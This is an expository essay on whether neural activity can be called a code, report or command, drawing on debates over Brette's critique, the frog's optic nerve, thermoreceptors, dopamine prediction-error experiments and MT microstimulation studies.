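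A decoder on an experimenter's computer could easily tell the difference, so its success doesn't show that a receiving cell could do the same. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) notes that some scientists consider only linear codes, which a weighted sum can recover, because an individual neuron could easily read them. The paper rejects this as a general rule. Real neurons do more than add, and networks of them can approximate functions of any complexity, including the comparison between the two halves of the screen. Researchers can therefore rule out very little by asking what a brain could respond to, and they have to find out by experiment what it does respond to.

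### Clerks and gears

Brette calls the picture behind the coding metaphor the "bureaucratic model of the brain". A clerk looks at an image and fills in a form for the orientation of a line. The next clerk reads the form, applies some rules and fills in another, perhaps for how much the image looks like a certain actress. Neurons differ from this picture in three ways. They affect cells that in turn affect them, whereas reading a form doesn't change it. A spike is over almost at once, but a form can wait on a desk for any length of time. Many neurons also fire without any stimulus, while no clerk acts without an instruction. Brette also wonders what the clerk in charge of locating a sound should write when there are two sounds.

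The satire fits textbook diagrams in which boxes pass finished results along arrows, but it fits communication in general less well. In a telephone call, both people speak in real time, and each affects what the other says next. Relatedly, Barack and Jaegle deny that coding entails discrete steps disconnected from physical time.

Barack and Jaegle's main defence concerns analysing a system by its parts. Brette had written in his article that function belongs to the whole organism, not its components. They answer that biologists routinely assign functions to organs, saying for example that kidneys clean the blood, even though the animal is what benefits. They add that scientists can define encoding in terms of variables that matter to the animal's survival. This is a convincing answer. In his response, Brette accepts that components have roles in a system, but he insists that the explanation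 lies in how they are organised.

Barack and Jaegle disagree with Brette more seriously about causes. Brette argues that coding assumes causes run in a line, from stimulus to code to decoder to behaviour, whereas in a brain they run in circles. Barack and Jaegle reply that each pair of elements can have a linear relation within a circular whole, and that scientists often approximate such systems by repeatedly calculating local effects. Brette's counterexample is a set of three gears in which each touches the other two. If the first turns clockwise, the other two must both turn anticlockwise. But those two also touch each other, so they must turn in opposite directions. The three gears therefore can't move, although any two of them could turn without the third.

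The gears show that nobody can understand a system from isolated pairs of parts, but they don't count against analysis by parts, because explaining the jam takes only a rule for each pair and a list of which gears touch. Someone who applied the rule repeatedly, as Barack and Jaegle recommend, would soon find the contradiction.

Brette's second example is harder to answer. An office has twelve employees and ten parking spaces. People who arrive early always find a space, and any latecomer who starts coming earlier will find one too. Both observation and intervention therefore suggest that arriving late causes the parking problem. But if everyone came an hour earlier, two people would still have nowhere to park. An experimenter who stimulates one group of cells and sees the monkey's choices change has likewise found a real effect, but it holds with everything else unchanged, and she may still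 misunderstand how the system works.

### Steering by the sun

In *Our understanding of neural codes rests on Shannon's foundations*, Gallistel (2019) defends the literal view. He treats perception as communication from the world to the brain. Shannon's theory requires a set of possible messages, and Gallistel holds that the brain's structure determines what they are. Many of these messages convey quantities, such as distances, directions and durations.

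This fills a gap left by the experiments. The experimenter decides which stimuli are possible in the laboratory, but nobody does so outside it. Gallistel's answer also provides a receiver, the brain as a whole, but leaves open where one part of the brain stops sending and another starts receiving. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) denies that the brain is "a channel with well-defined sources and receivers", and asks whether a scientist should decode the whole brain, the cortex or some smaller region, and whether to look at neurons or synapses.

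Gallistel's best argument concerns the arithmetic of navigation. An animal that steers by the sun on a compass course of 240 degrees, roughly west-southwest, must keep the sun 60 degrees to its left at midday, when the sun is due south at 180 degrees. Later, when the sun has moved to 225 degrees, the animal must keep it only 15 degrees to its left. The correct angle is always the course minus the sun's direction. Gallistel concludes that the animal's brain must perform this subtraction, and so must encode both quantities.

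Brette replies that the evidence is all about behaviour. It shows that the animal flies as if its brain were subtracting one number from another. He credits another commentator, Rahnev, with explaining why this doesn't establish that the brain does so. Similarly, a motor can keep a telescope pointed at a star by turning it slowly against the rotation of the earth. An equation for where the telescope should point contains a subtraction, but the motor doesn't perform that subtraction.

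The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gallistel. A telescope motor follows a fixed routine, while an animal that can set off for several places at any time of day needs one internal state that varies with the destination and another that tracks the sun's position. The more freely the animal combines destinations and times, the more reasonable it is to suspect that its brain keeps the two quantities separate. But Gallistel's "must" is still too strong, because scientists have to look inside the animal to find out whether separate states exist and whether later cells respond to the difference between them.

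### The optic nerve

Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, thinks that Brette is mostly right but that the point makes little difference. He agrees that a causal process lets the organism do what it does, with no little man at the receiving end. But he considers it "harmless" to call the activity of sensory pathways a code, because Shannon's theory is about how faithfully a signal is transmitted, not how it is interpreted. To show that the word does harm, Harnad says, Brette would have to find an ability that nobody could explain causally while using it. He adds that Brette's preferred term, "representation", raises the same question of what is represented and to whom.

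Brette partly agrees. He writes that a communication metaphor is useful when the problem really is one of communication, and the optic nerve comes close. The human retina has over a hundred million light-sensitive cells, but only about a million fibres leave it for the brain. Activity passes through this bottleneck mainly in one direction. In 1961 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory pathways encode their input efficiently, which for the retina means not wasting the nerve's limited capacity on repetition. Suppose two neighbouring points in an image are each bright half the time and match on 90% of occasions. Together they have an entropy of 1 + 0.47 = 1.47 bits, so using a full bit for each would take more capacity than necessary. The same reasoning applies to an engineered cable, and it doesn't depend on whether anything at the other end understands the image.

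Brette sees limits even here. Barlow himself recognised that the coding view leaves out other ways to study the retina, such as treating it as part of the animal's reaction to particular things it needs to notice. Adaptation is another difficulty. Scientists sometimes explain it as a way to send more information, since it keeps a neuron sensitive to changes. But if the same light produces 40 spikes a second at first and 20 later, a receiver that takes 20 to mean a dimmer light will be wrong. The experimenter knows how the code has changed, but Brette reasonably argues that anyone who credits adaptation with improving communication must show that the rest of the animal compensates for the change.

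Brette's best evidence on Harnad's challenge is the later history of the cells in the lateral superior olive. In 2018 researchers reported that earlier experimenters had recorded from local cells and missed the principal neurons, which send their spikes to other areas and fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side. For decades, the standard account of how the lateral superior olive encodes loudness differences had rested on the wrong cells. This doesn't meet the challenge as Harnad stated it, because scientists could explain the ability and still call the activity a code, but it suggests that the word is not always harmless. The experimenters had found a correspondence that fitted their theory, and tracing where the recorded cells sent their spikes might have exposed the mistake sooner.

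In 2019, Brette answered that by "representation" he meant a process, not something for an inner reader to look at. He has since become more sceptical. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2026), *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts*, he listed representations, coding, information, computation and prediction as insufficient to explain cognition.

Feedback makes the comparison with messages harder to sustain in the brain than in the retina. Few fibres run back to the retina, but cells in the primary visual cortex change their tuning according to the task the animal is doing. The same spikes can then correspond to different features at different times, which rules out a single fixed codebook for the visual cortex. Gilbert and Li, who reviewed such findings in 2013, suggested that higher areas instruct these cells to perform a calculation and can therefore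 interpret the result. Brette asks what happens if several higher areas send conflicting instructions. His question needs an answer, but feedback alone doesn't rule out messages. A captain who asks a lookout to watch for rocks instead of boats will understand the next shout differently.

The last difficulty Brette raises is that some features may not exist until a brain constructs them. Light has a wavelength and an intensity before it reaches the eye, so it makes sense to ask how well the retina transmits them. But if "tree" is a category that minds impose on the world, the brain can't receive it from the world. Schultz and Gava objected that processing can only lose information, not build it. Brette replied that he was using "information" to mean the knowledge an organism builds up, much as scientists do, and not in Shannon's sense.

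Both sides are partly right about rightward motion. On a typical laboratory screen, dots appear in one set of positions and then in another, and their "motion" is a relation between successive images. Any information MT cells carry about that relation must already have been available in the activity of the optic nerve, as Schultz and Gava would expect. But some part of the visual system has to compare the images before any cell can respond to direction as such, so the rightward cell is not just passing on something it received from the retina.

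A constructed feature may still be the content of a message. Brette describes a children's book in which some animals find a potty. The frog takes it for a bathtub, the dog for a bowl and the mouse for a slide. He uses the story to show that what an animal perceives depends on what it can do. But the dog could be wrong about whether the potty would hold enough water for it to drink from, because that is a fact about the potty and the dog.

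## Reports and commands: whether neural activity can be false

The rightward cell gives a high response on one leftward trial in ten. These responses are false only if they are reports, and a report needs a standard of correctness, meaning some fact about what the firing ought to match. A correlation doesn't supply that standard. The figures given earlier for the cell are consistent with at least three different contents, and each would make the cell's responses false on different occasions.

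| Possible content of a high response | A high response to leftward motion | If 90% of trials become rightward |
|---|---|---|
| "The dots are drifting right" | False | False less often |
| "There is a 90% chance that the dots are drifting right" | Not false by itself, since one such trial in ten should be leftward | Too cautious, because the chance is now 99% |
| "The evidence favours right over left by nine to one" | True, though misleading | Still true |

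The cell fires in the same way in all three rows. To choose between the three contents, a scientist would have to find out how the receiving cells use the spikes. If those cells combine the spikes with a separate estimate of how common rightward motion is, the third content fits best. If they respond to the spikes alone, one of the other two may fit better.

### One list, two uses

Commands also have a standard, but it applies to what is done in response rather than to the command itself. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, illustrates this with a grocery list. If a shopper uses the list to decide what to buy, any mismatch between the list and the bag is the shopper's mistake. If someone uses the same list as an inventory of what is already in the bag, a mismatch means the list is wrong. Millikan calls the first use directive and the second descriptive. The words are the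 same in both uses, so nobody could tell a report from a command by examining the list alone.

Revere's lanterns are ambiguous in the same way. In *Convention*, Lewis suggested looking at which player deliberates. The lantern signal is a report if Revere weighs it against other news before he acts, and a command if the sexton has already weighed everything and Revere just follows the signal. The standard game does not determine which it is. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, Huttegger explores whether theorists can build the distinction into signalling games at a basic level.

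Neurons don't deliberate, but receivers differ in whether they combine a signal with many others. A healthy muscle fibre contracts almost every time its motor neuron fires, which makes the motor neuron's spikes look like commands. LIP cells combine spikes from MT with other inputs, so by the same test the rightward cell's spikes look more like reports.

Ward (2026) sets a stricter condition for commands, or directive representations. A state qualifies only if it helps explain how a system reaches a particular outcome while conditions inside or outside it vary, and only if it isn't tied to a single behaviour. A state that kept a monkey's hand on course for a grape, whichever muscles the movement needed, could qualify. The motor neuron's spikes probably don't, because they do the same thing to the same muscle every time. Ward concludes that scientists should attribute directive representations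 much more sparingly.

Millikan thinks the simplest representations are reports and commands at once. She names them after the pushmi-pullyu, an animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call is wrong if there is no food, and it also directs the chicks to come. If the call were only a report, the chicks would need to work out what to do about the food.

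Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that this idea is too broad. Combined with the core claims of teleosemantics, it implies that every representation both describes and directs. Millikan introduced the category of pushmi-pullyu representations to distinguish simple representations from more sophisticated ones, and it can't do that if it includes them all. For neuroscience, this would mean that whether a signal is a report or a command is often a bad question. Scientists could still ask how closely the signal is tied to states of the world and how closely it is tied to responses.

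### Pain as a command

Suppose that a person's foot is in one of eight equally likely states. Four are painful injuries (a sprain, a cut, a burn and a broken bone) and four are harmless and painless. The person rests the foot when it hurts and walks on it otherwise. Learning whether the foot hurts reduces an observer's uncertainty about its state from 3 bits to 2, since four states are still possible. It reduces the observer's uncertainty about what the person will do from 1 bit to 0.

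This kind of asymmetry supports the view that pain is mainly a command. *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* (Martínez and Klein, 2016) defends this view using a signalling game played inside one organism. The view also handles phantom pain well. It treats pain in an amputated foot as a command to protect the foot, which is impossible to obey but not false, whereas a report of damage to the foot would be false.

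However, the asymmetry depends on how one counts the states. If the foot has only two states, "injured" and "harmless", pain removes all uncertainty about both the state and the act. A defender of the command view therefore has to show that burns and sprains really are different kinds of thing that require the same response. That is plausible for injuries, which differ in their causes and in the tissues they damage. It is less plausible for the rightward cell, because leftward and rightward motion already form a natural pair of states.

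Coninx (2020), in *Pain experiences and their link to action*, argues that pain and action are too loosely linked for the command view to work. On that view, as Coninx describes it, pains demand that people act in a certain way and don't indicate the condition of the body at all. A satisfactory version would have to name an action for each pain, such that a demand for that action is both necessary and sufficient for having the pain. Coninx argues that no version does this. Headaches are a difficult case because there is often nothing obvious to protect or rest. The objection is to a theory of what pain experiences are, so it doesn't rule out that some nerve signals from an injured foot work as commands to the muscles, for example in the reflex that pulls the foot off a nail before the person feels anything.

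### What the frog's optic nerve conveys

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recorded from the fibres that run from a frog's eye to its brain. They moved objects across the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the eye, and found that fibres of one kind responded best to a small dark object that entered their part of the visual field and moved about in it. These fibres stayed quiet when the researchers moved a colour photograph of grass and flowers across the field. They fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved over the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. The researchers asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach.

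Frogs also snap at small dark pellets. Whether the fibre's response to a pellet is an error depends on whether its content is "fly", "small dark moving thing" or "snap!" The experiments rule out many other contents, such as "something is moving", but none of these three. In the frog's natural surroundings most small dark moving things were edible, so natural selection worked on all three together.

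A crude causal theory identifies the content with whatever makes the fibre fire. Pellets make it fire too, so the content would be "fly or pellet", and a response to a pellet would not be an error. Limiting the theory to normal causes doesn't remove the difficulty, because one effect can have several normal causes. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* give the example of a red face, which may come from sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a better causal theory, in which some causes depend on others. Flies set off the response only because they are small, dark and moving, whereas other small dark moving things would set it off even if flies didn't. On this theory the content is "small dark moving thing", so a response to a pellet is correct.

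In Dretske's functional theory, as Metapsychology's *Varieties of Meaning* summarises it, a natural sign becomes a representation when it has the function of carrying information. The philosopher Karen Neander, who developed a related theory, also favours "small dark moving thing" for the frog, because this is the content that helps biologists explain how the frog's visual system works. On that reading, a damaged fibre that fired at a large pale leaf would misrepresent the leaf, but a healthy fibre that fires at a pellet is performing its function.

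Millikan looks at the consumer, the part of the frog that uses the signal. Snapping helped earlier frogs only when it brought them food, so the content is roughly "frog food", and the response to a pellet is false even though the eye has worked perfectly. In *A theory of representation to complement TEC* (2002), she holds that even primitive representations are mostly about things at a distance, and that they both state facts and direct action, so the frog's signal would also mean "snap!"

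These theories may apply to different parts of the animal. The optic fibre is several stages away from the tongue, and a well-fed frog can ignore a passing fly, so by Lewis's test the fibre's activity is more of a report than a command. Neander's content suits this activity because later cells still have to combine it with other inputs. A state just before the strike has fewer uses, so "food, snap!" is more plausible there. But no experiment on today's frogs can decide between "fly" and "frog food", and a scientist who only needs to predict the strike has no reason to choose.

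### Receptors that are not thermometers

The philosopher Kathleen Akins questions the assumption behind all these contents, that a sense organ's job is to record some feature of the world. Her main example in *Of Sensory Systems and the "Aboutness" of Mental States* (1996) is the sense of temperature. Receptors that behaved like thermometers could record the temperature of the skin, with one firing rate for each temperature and the same rule everywhere on the body, but human skin works quite differently.

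The skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, and others that respond to painful extremes. A cold receptor fires fastest at a moderately cool temperature and more slowly on either side of it, so a single firing rate can go with two different temperatures. It also responds to change, firing in a burst when the skin cools and then settling down even if the skin stays cool. The mix of receptors varies from one part of the body to another. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

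Akins thinks this system is better understood as serving the body's needs than as measuring temperature, because as a thermometer it would constantly be wrong. Rapid cooling can be dangerous before the skin gets very cold, and some parts of the body need more protection than others. She calls such senses narcissistic because they respond to a stimulus according to how it affects the animal. If sense organs don't have the job of detecting features of the world, theories that base content on detection start from a false assumption.

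Akins's argument is very effective against "the skin is at 20 degrees", but less effective against contents that mention the body, such as "this patch of skin is losing heat too fast". That is a claim about the animal and its surroundings, and a receptor's firing could be wrong about it. Many cold receptors fire again when the skin touches something hotter than about 45 degrees, and people may briefly feel cold. If the firing is about heat loss, this is an error, just as it would be for a thermometer. A defender of content can accept Akins's physiology and conclude that scientists have often guessed the wrong content. But "too fast" is close to "do something about it", so the remaining content is partly a command.

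The same doubt applies to the rightward cell. A monkey outside the laboratory needs to know whether a branch is about to hit it and how its own movement is changing what it sees, and the cell's activity may help with both in ways that no list of directions captures.

### A signal with a formula

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain offer a better test, because their proposed content is a quantity that researchers can calculate. The formula comes from temporal difference learning, a method that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s for programs that learn by trial and error:

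δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward received now. V(current) is the value of the situation the learner is just leaving, meaning the total reward it predicted from there, and V(next) is the value of the situation it is entering. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error. Take the moment when a drop of juice worth 1 is due, with nothing further to come, so that V(next) is 0:

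| What happens | r | V(current) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Juice arrives as expected | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The formula also covers a tone that predicts juice. If the tone is unexpected, r and V(current) are both 0, but V(next) is 1. With γ at 0.9, the error is +0.9, although the animal hasn't received any juice yet.

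The learner uses the error to correct its prediction, and stops learning when the error is 0. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (2026) fitted monkeys' behaviour with a simple version in which each new prediction is the old one plus a fixed fraction of the error. If the prediction starts at 0, the fraction is 0.2 and every trial brings a reward of 1, the errors on successive trials are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on towards 0.

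In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out how well the dopamine neurons Schultz had recorded in monkeys matched this formula. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55 to 80% of the recorded cells fired faster after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. Their firing didn't change after a fully expected reward, and it slowed when an expected reward didn't come. The rise lasts only a tenth or two of a second (*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, 2019). In 1998 Jeffrey Hollerman and Schultz, in the paper with "report an error" in its title, found that when juice came half a second late, firing dipped at the usual time and rose when the juice arrived.

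Even a close match is only a correlation. To show that the firing is a signal, researchers had to change it and see whether learning changed too.

### A laser and a false report

Once rats have learned that a tone precedes sugar water, they learn little about a lamp that later flashes with the tone, an effect psychologists call blocking. The tone already predicts the sugar water, so there is no prediction error to learn from. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, trained rats this way after putting a light-sensitive protein into the dopamine neurons of some of them. In the trials that paired the tone with the lamp, a laser made those neurons fire for a second each time the sugar water arrived.

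The next day the researchers flashed the lamp alone. Rats that had been stimulated at the moment of reward went to the reward port more than rats without the protein or rats stimulated between trials. So the stimulation had made them learn about a cue they would normally ignore. The effect was clear on the first of three test trials, but the difference between the groups across all three just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055).

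In another experiment the sugar water stopped coming. Rats normally give up visiting the port, but they gave up more slowly if the laser made their dopamine neurons fire when the reward was due. The difference lasted into the next day, when there was no stimulation. Steinberg and colleagues also checked whether the laser simply made sugar water more attractive. They paired the laser with one of two flavours, and the rats didn't come to prefer that flavour.

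If dopamine activity is a report that things have turned out better than expected, the laser produced a false report. The sugar water was exactly as good as the rats had predicted, but they learned as though it had been better. Successful deception is good evidence that a signal is a report, because it shows that something relies on the signal in place of the facts. But the result fits equally well with a command. The activity could mean "strengthen the link with whatever came just before", in which case the rats' brains carried out a pointless command and nothing was false.

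Later experiments cast doubt on the word "reward" in "reward prediction error". In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which. The cues before the stimulation didn't gain value of their own, although the formula predicts that they should. The rats instead linked the cues to the events that came next, even when those events were worthless. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, and found that its release tracked errors in predicting the cues as well as rewards. Both findings are compatible with dopamine activity being a report of error, but the error would be in predicting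 what happens next in general, not just reward.

### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the standard formula altogether. In their account an animal that gets a reward looks back in memory for what came before it. Dopamine release marks an event as a "meaningful causal target", which means one whose cause the animal should learn. To turn this backward-looking knowledge into a forecast, their model uses Bayes' rule:

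p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a mouse has heard 200 tones and received 100 drops of sugar water, each preceded by a tone. The probability that a tone came before a given drop, p(cue | reward), is 1. There were half as many drops as tones, so the probability that a tone will lead to a drop is 1 × 100/200, or 50%.

The two accounts usually predict similar dopamine responses, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the predictions differ. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, on average every 12 seconds. The standard account predicts that the response to a drop will start high and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but the response grew in every animal. In another test, the mice stopped licking once they learned that a cue no longer led to sugar,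 but the cue still evoked dopamine release long afterwards. When the researchers suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the reward, the mice still learned about the first cue, a result the standard account had ruled out.

These tests count against a particular family of models. To apply temporal difference learning, a theorist must decide how the animal divides time into situations, and Jeong and colleagues admit that nobody could refute the theory if given enough freedom in that choice. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) used this freedom in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that a cue led to a reward, then gave extra rewards between trials. Licking and dopamine responses to the cue fell if the extra rewards came without warning, but stayed the same if another cue preceded them. The original cue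 preceded a smaller share of the rewards in both cases, so the responses should have fallen in both on the backward-looking account. A temporal difference model with a suitable description of the time between trials could explain the difference. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the findings to reaffirm the standard view.

Supporters of the rival account replied in January 2026 with *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which calls the conclusion premature because mice may treat two cues for the same reward as one kind of cue. If so, every reward in the announced condition still followed a cue of that kind, so the association would survive.

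A month later, in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) published a result that is harder for the standard account to explain. Mice that heard a tone and received sugar water about once a minute needed 94 trials on average to start licking at the tone, while mice given the same trials ten minutes apart needed about 9. Both groups therefore took roughly an hour and a half to learn, and the first gained nothing from its extra trials. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the second group. The backward-looking model predicts this because it updates the association at each reward and gives more weight to rarer rewards. The temporal difference models that the researchers tested do not, although one came fairly close to the mice's behaviour when the researchers scaled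 its learning rate by hand. The backward-looking model's rule is less accurate when rewards are an hour apart, where it predicts learning within 1.3 trials but the mice took 3.6.

Neither account has won. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal difference framework substantially or to abandon it.

### What dopamine does

The rival accounts imply different standards of correctness. Suppose a mouse gets a drop of sugar water that it fully expected but whose cause it has not yet worked out, and a burst of dopamine follows. The burst is false if it reports a prediction error, but correct if it marks an event whose cause the mouse should learn. Researchers can't tell which it does from a recording of the burst, because the burst is the same in both cases. They have to establish whether the dopamine goes on to correct a prediction or to start a search through memory.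 Once they know that, there is little left to discover about the burst's content.

The definition of a meaningful causal target also contains the word "should". A signal that picks out events whose causes the animal should learn is at least partly a command to learn them. On the standard account, the signal is also partly a command, since the error sets the size and direction of the change in the learner's prediction. On either account, dopamine looks like one of Millikan's two-way signals.

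Dopamine may also direct behaviour immediately, as well as later through what the animal has learned. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) presents evidence that brief dopamine activity itself helps to drive the response to a cue. If a burst makes a mouse lick straight away, "report" describes only part of its role.

Dopamine may also mean different things in different parts of the brain. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) models dopamine release in one part of the striatum, a large structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine, as the error in a prediction based only on the stimulus. This signal leaves out any other grounds the animal has for expecting a reward. It would often be false as a report about everything the animal expects, but it could be accurate about the partial prediction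 that the receiving cells need to correct. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) likewise finds that dopamine responses only partly reflect prediction error and that they differ between regions. A claim that dopamine reports something therefore needs to specify where the dopamine is released and which cells respond to it.

When dopamine release departs from the formula, a scientist can conclude either that the report was false or that the release was never a report of that quantity. Jeong and colleagues reasonably draw the second conclusion, because the departures were regular and happened in healthy mice under ordinary conditions. The first is more attractive when something unusual interferes. According to David Redish's 2004 theory of addiction, drugs such as cocaine produce a surge of dopamine that no prediction can cancel.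 The prediction error after an ordinary reward shrinks to 0 as the prediction improves, but after the drug it stays positive, so the value the brain assigns to taking the drug keeps rising. The theory is disputed, but it uses the idea of a false report to explain why a person would keep learning to want a thing that is no better than they expected.

### Whether function is enough for content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that any of this amounts to content. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they argue that covariation isn't content, however much of it there is and however precise it is. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but the rings have no content about its age that could be true or false. Hutto and Myin conclude that explaining content in terms of information fails if information is just covariation, and is circular if information already has content.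 They call this the hard problem of content.

Teleosemantics adds functions to covariation. Unlike the tree's rings, which have no function of varying with its age, the frog's optic fibres were selected for what they do, so there is a standard that their responses can fail to meet. Hutto and Myin accept that natural selection can fit an animal's responses to particular things, such as flies, but they reply that failing to perform a function is not the same as being false. A heart that stops pumping, for example, has failed without making a false claim.

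The functional answer is that signals can fail in a way that hearts usually don't. When a heart fails, part of it has broken or something has stopped it from working. When the rightward cell responds strongly to leftward motion and the monkey looks the wrong way, every cell may have worked normally. The monkey makes the mistake because the spikes don't match the dots, and later cells respond to the spikes as they would if the dots were drifting right. Steinberg's rats learned about the lamp for a similar reason. Their learning mechanisms worked normally, and the problem was the relation between the dopamine activity and the sugar water.

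This difference is real, but it isn't unique to nerve cells. In an allergy, immune cells that are working properly attack harmless pollen much as they would attack a parasite, and a mismatch again explains the sneezing. A liberal such as Artiga could say that the immune system misrepresents the pollen. Hutto and Myin would say that its response is misdirected, and so is the rightward cell's. They can point to the frog in support, since a standard that doesn't distinguish "fly" from "frog food" is much coarser than the content of a sentence.

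Both sides can agree on everything the experiments show about the cell. If "false" requires content as definite as an English sentence's, no one has shown that the cell's spikes are ever false. A neuroscientist who calls the spikes a report needs a weaker standard, under which a report is false when it occurs without the condition that explains why responding to it usually succeeds. She would have to identify that condition independently of the spikes and show that, when it is absent, the animal makes a mistake because downstream cells responded to the spikes.

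## Experiments on whether the brain uses what researchers decode

A researcher who decodes the direction of the dots from a monkey's MT activity has shown that the information can be extracted, but not that the monkey uses it. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory published *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, for which twelve laboratories recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice. Each mouse saw a striped patch on one side of a screen and turned a small wheel to bring it to the middle. The researchers found activity related to the coming movement almost everywhere in the brain. Some areas may cause the turn, while others may receive a copy of the command or respond to a change in posture that comes just before it. Recordings alone don't show which areas do what, so this result doesn't establish that almost every part of the brain decides which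 way to turn the wheel.

### The ripeness of an apple

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, set out four kinds of finding that bear on whether a neural response represents something. The 2026 version of the paper, *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, calls them sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. In its main example, a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them while researchers record a neural response, r. The researchers suspect that r represents the ripeness of the apple, s. They also have to consider other features, n, such as the apple's colour. Three of the four dimensions have formulas, which use entropy and mutual information:

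Sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Invariance = 1 − I(n; r|s) / H(r|s)

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes. Specificity, which other researchers have called coding efficiency, is the share of the response's variability that is associated with ripeness. In the formula for invariance, I(n; r|s) is the information the response provides about colour when it is already known whether the apple is ripe. Invariance is 1 when this information is zero.

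A hypothetical example shows why invariance matters. Suppose half of the apples are red and half are green, and 90% of the red ones are ripe but only 10% of the green ones. One cell fires strongly for every red apple and never for a green one. Another fires strongly for 90% of ripe apples and 10% of unripe ones, regardless of colour.

| | Cell that follows colour | Cell that follows ripeness |
|---|---|---|
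| Sensitivity to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Specificity to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Invariance to colour | 0 | 1 |
| Sensitivity to ripeness among apples of one colour | 0 | 0.45 |

A decoder for ripeness would do equally well with a cell that responds to ripeness or one that responds to colour. Researchers can tell the two cells apart only by holding colour fixed, because the colour cell responds the same way to every red apple, ripe or not. Pohl and colleagues recommend testing with a variety of apple that can be green when ripe. This works for colour because it is an obvious alternative explanation, but researchers can't hold fixed a feature they haven't thought of.

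Researchers can also miss a feature that a cell follows. For example, a cell might fire only when the two halves of the screen move in different directions. If each half moves right or left at random, the cell's sensitivity to the direction of either half alone is 0, but its sensitivity to whether the directions differ is 1. A researcher who tested only each half's direction separately would conclude that the cell carried no information about the display.

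A response is functional if later processes use it as their source of information about the feature, as when the participant eats the apple because r was high. The functionality dimension has no formula of the same kind because, as Pohl and colleagues put it, "Use implies causality", and measures of information don't distinguish causes from correlations. Activity might spill over from r into a neighbouring area, or another area might monitor what the participant does. Both areas could carry information about the apple and the decision to eat it without contributing to that decision.

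Researchers can exclude some of these possibilities by keeping the stimulus constant. In a 1998 experiment, monkeys looked at moving dots that seemed to lie on a rotating transparent cylinder. The cylinder appears to turn first one way and then the other, even though the dots keep moving in the same way. MT activity predicted which direction the monkeys would report. The stimulus was the same each time, so it could not explain the match, but something else in the brain, such as an expectation, might have influenced both MT and the report. To exclude that, experimenters have to change the MT activity themselves.

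### Stimulating area MT

In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990), Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome tested whether stimulating MT cells changes a monkey's judgement of which way dots are moving. Neighbouring MT cells tend to prefer similar directions, so a weak current from an electrode excites a cluster of cells with roughly the same preference. The researchers put the dots in the part of the visual field to which the cluster responded and made the task hard by moving only some of them together. The monkey had to choose between the cluster's preferred direction and the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed a current through the electrode while the dots were visible.

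In a larger series that Salzman and colleagues published in 1992, stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices in 89 of 139 experiments. In 86 of those 89, the monkeys chose the cluster's preferred direction more often. For example, they chose "right" more often when the electrode was among cells like the rightward cell.

Chemical lesions of MT impaired motion perception in monkeys, and magnetic pulses over the corresponding area did the same in people. These results show that the area matters for seeing motion, but electrical stimulation provides more specific evidence. Damage could impair a monkey's choices in many ways. If a current shifts choices to the right at one electrode and to the left at another, the effect is much harder to explain unless later cells treat the activity at the two sites as the tuning curves would suggest.

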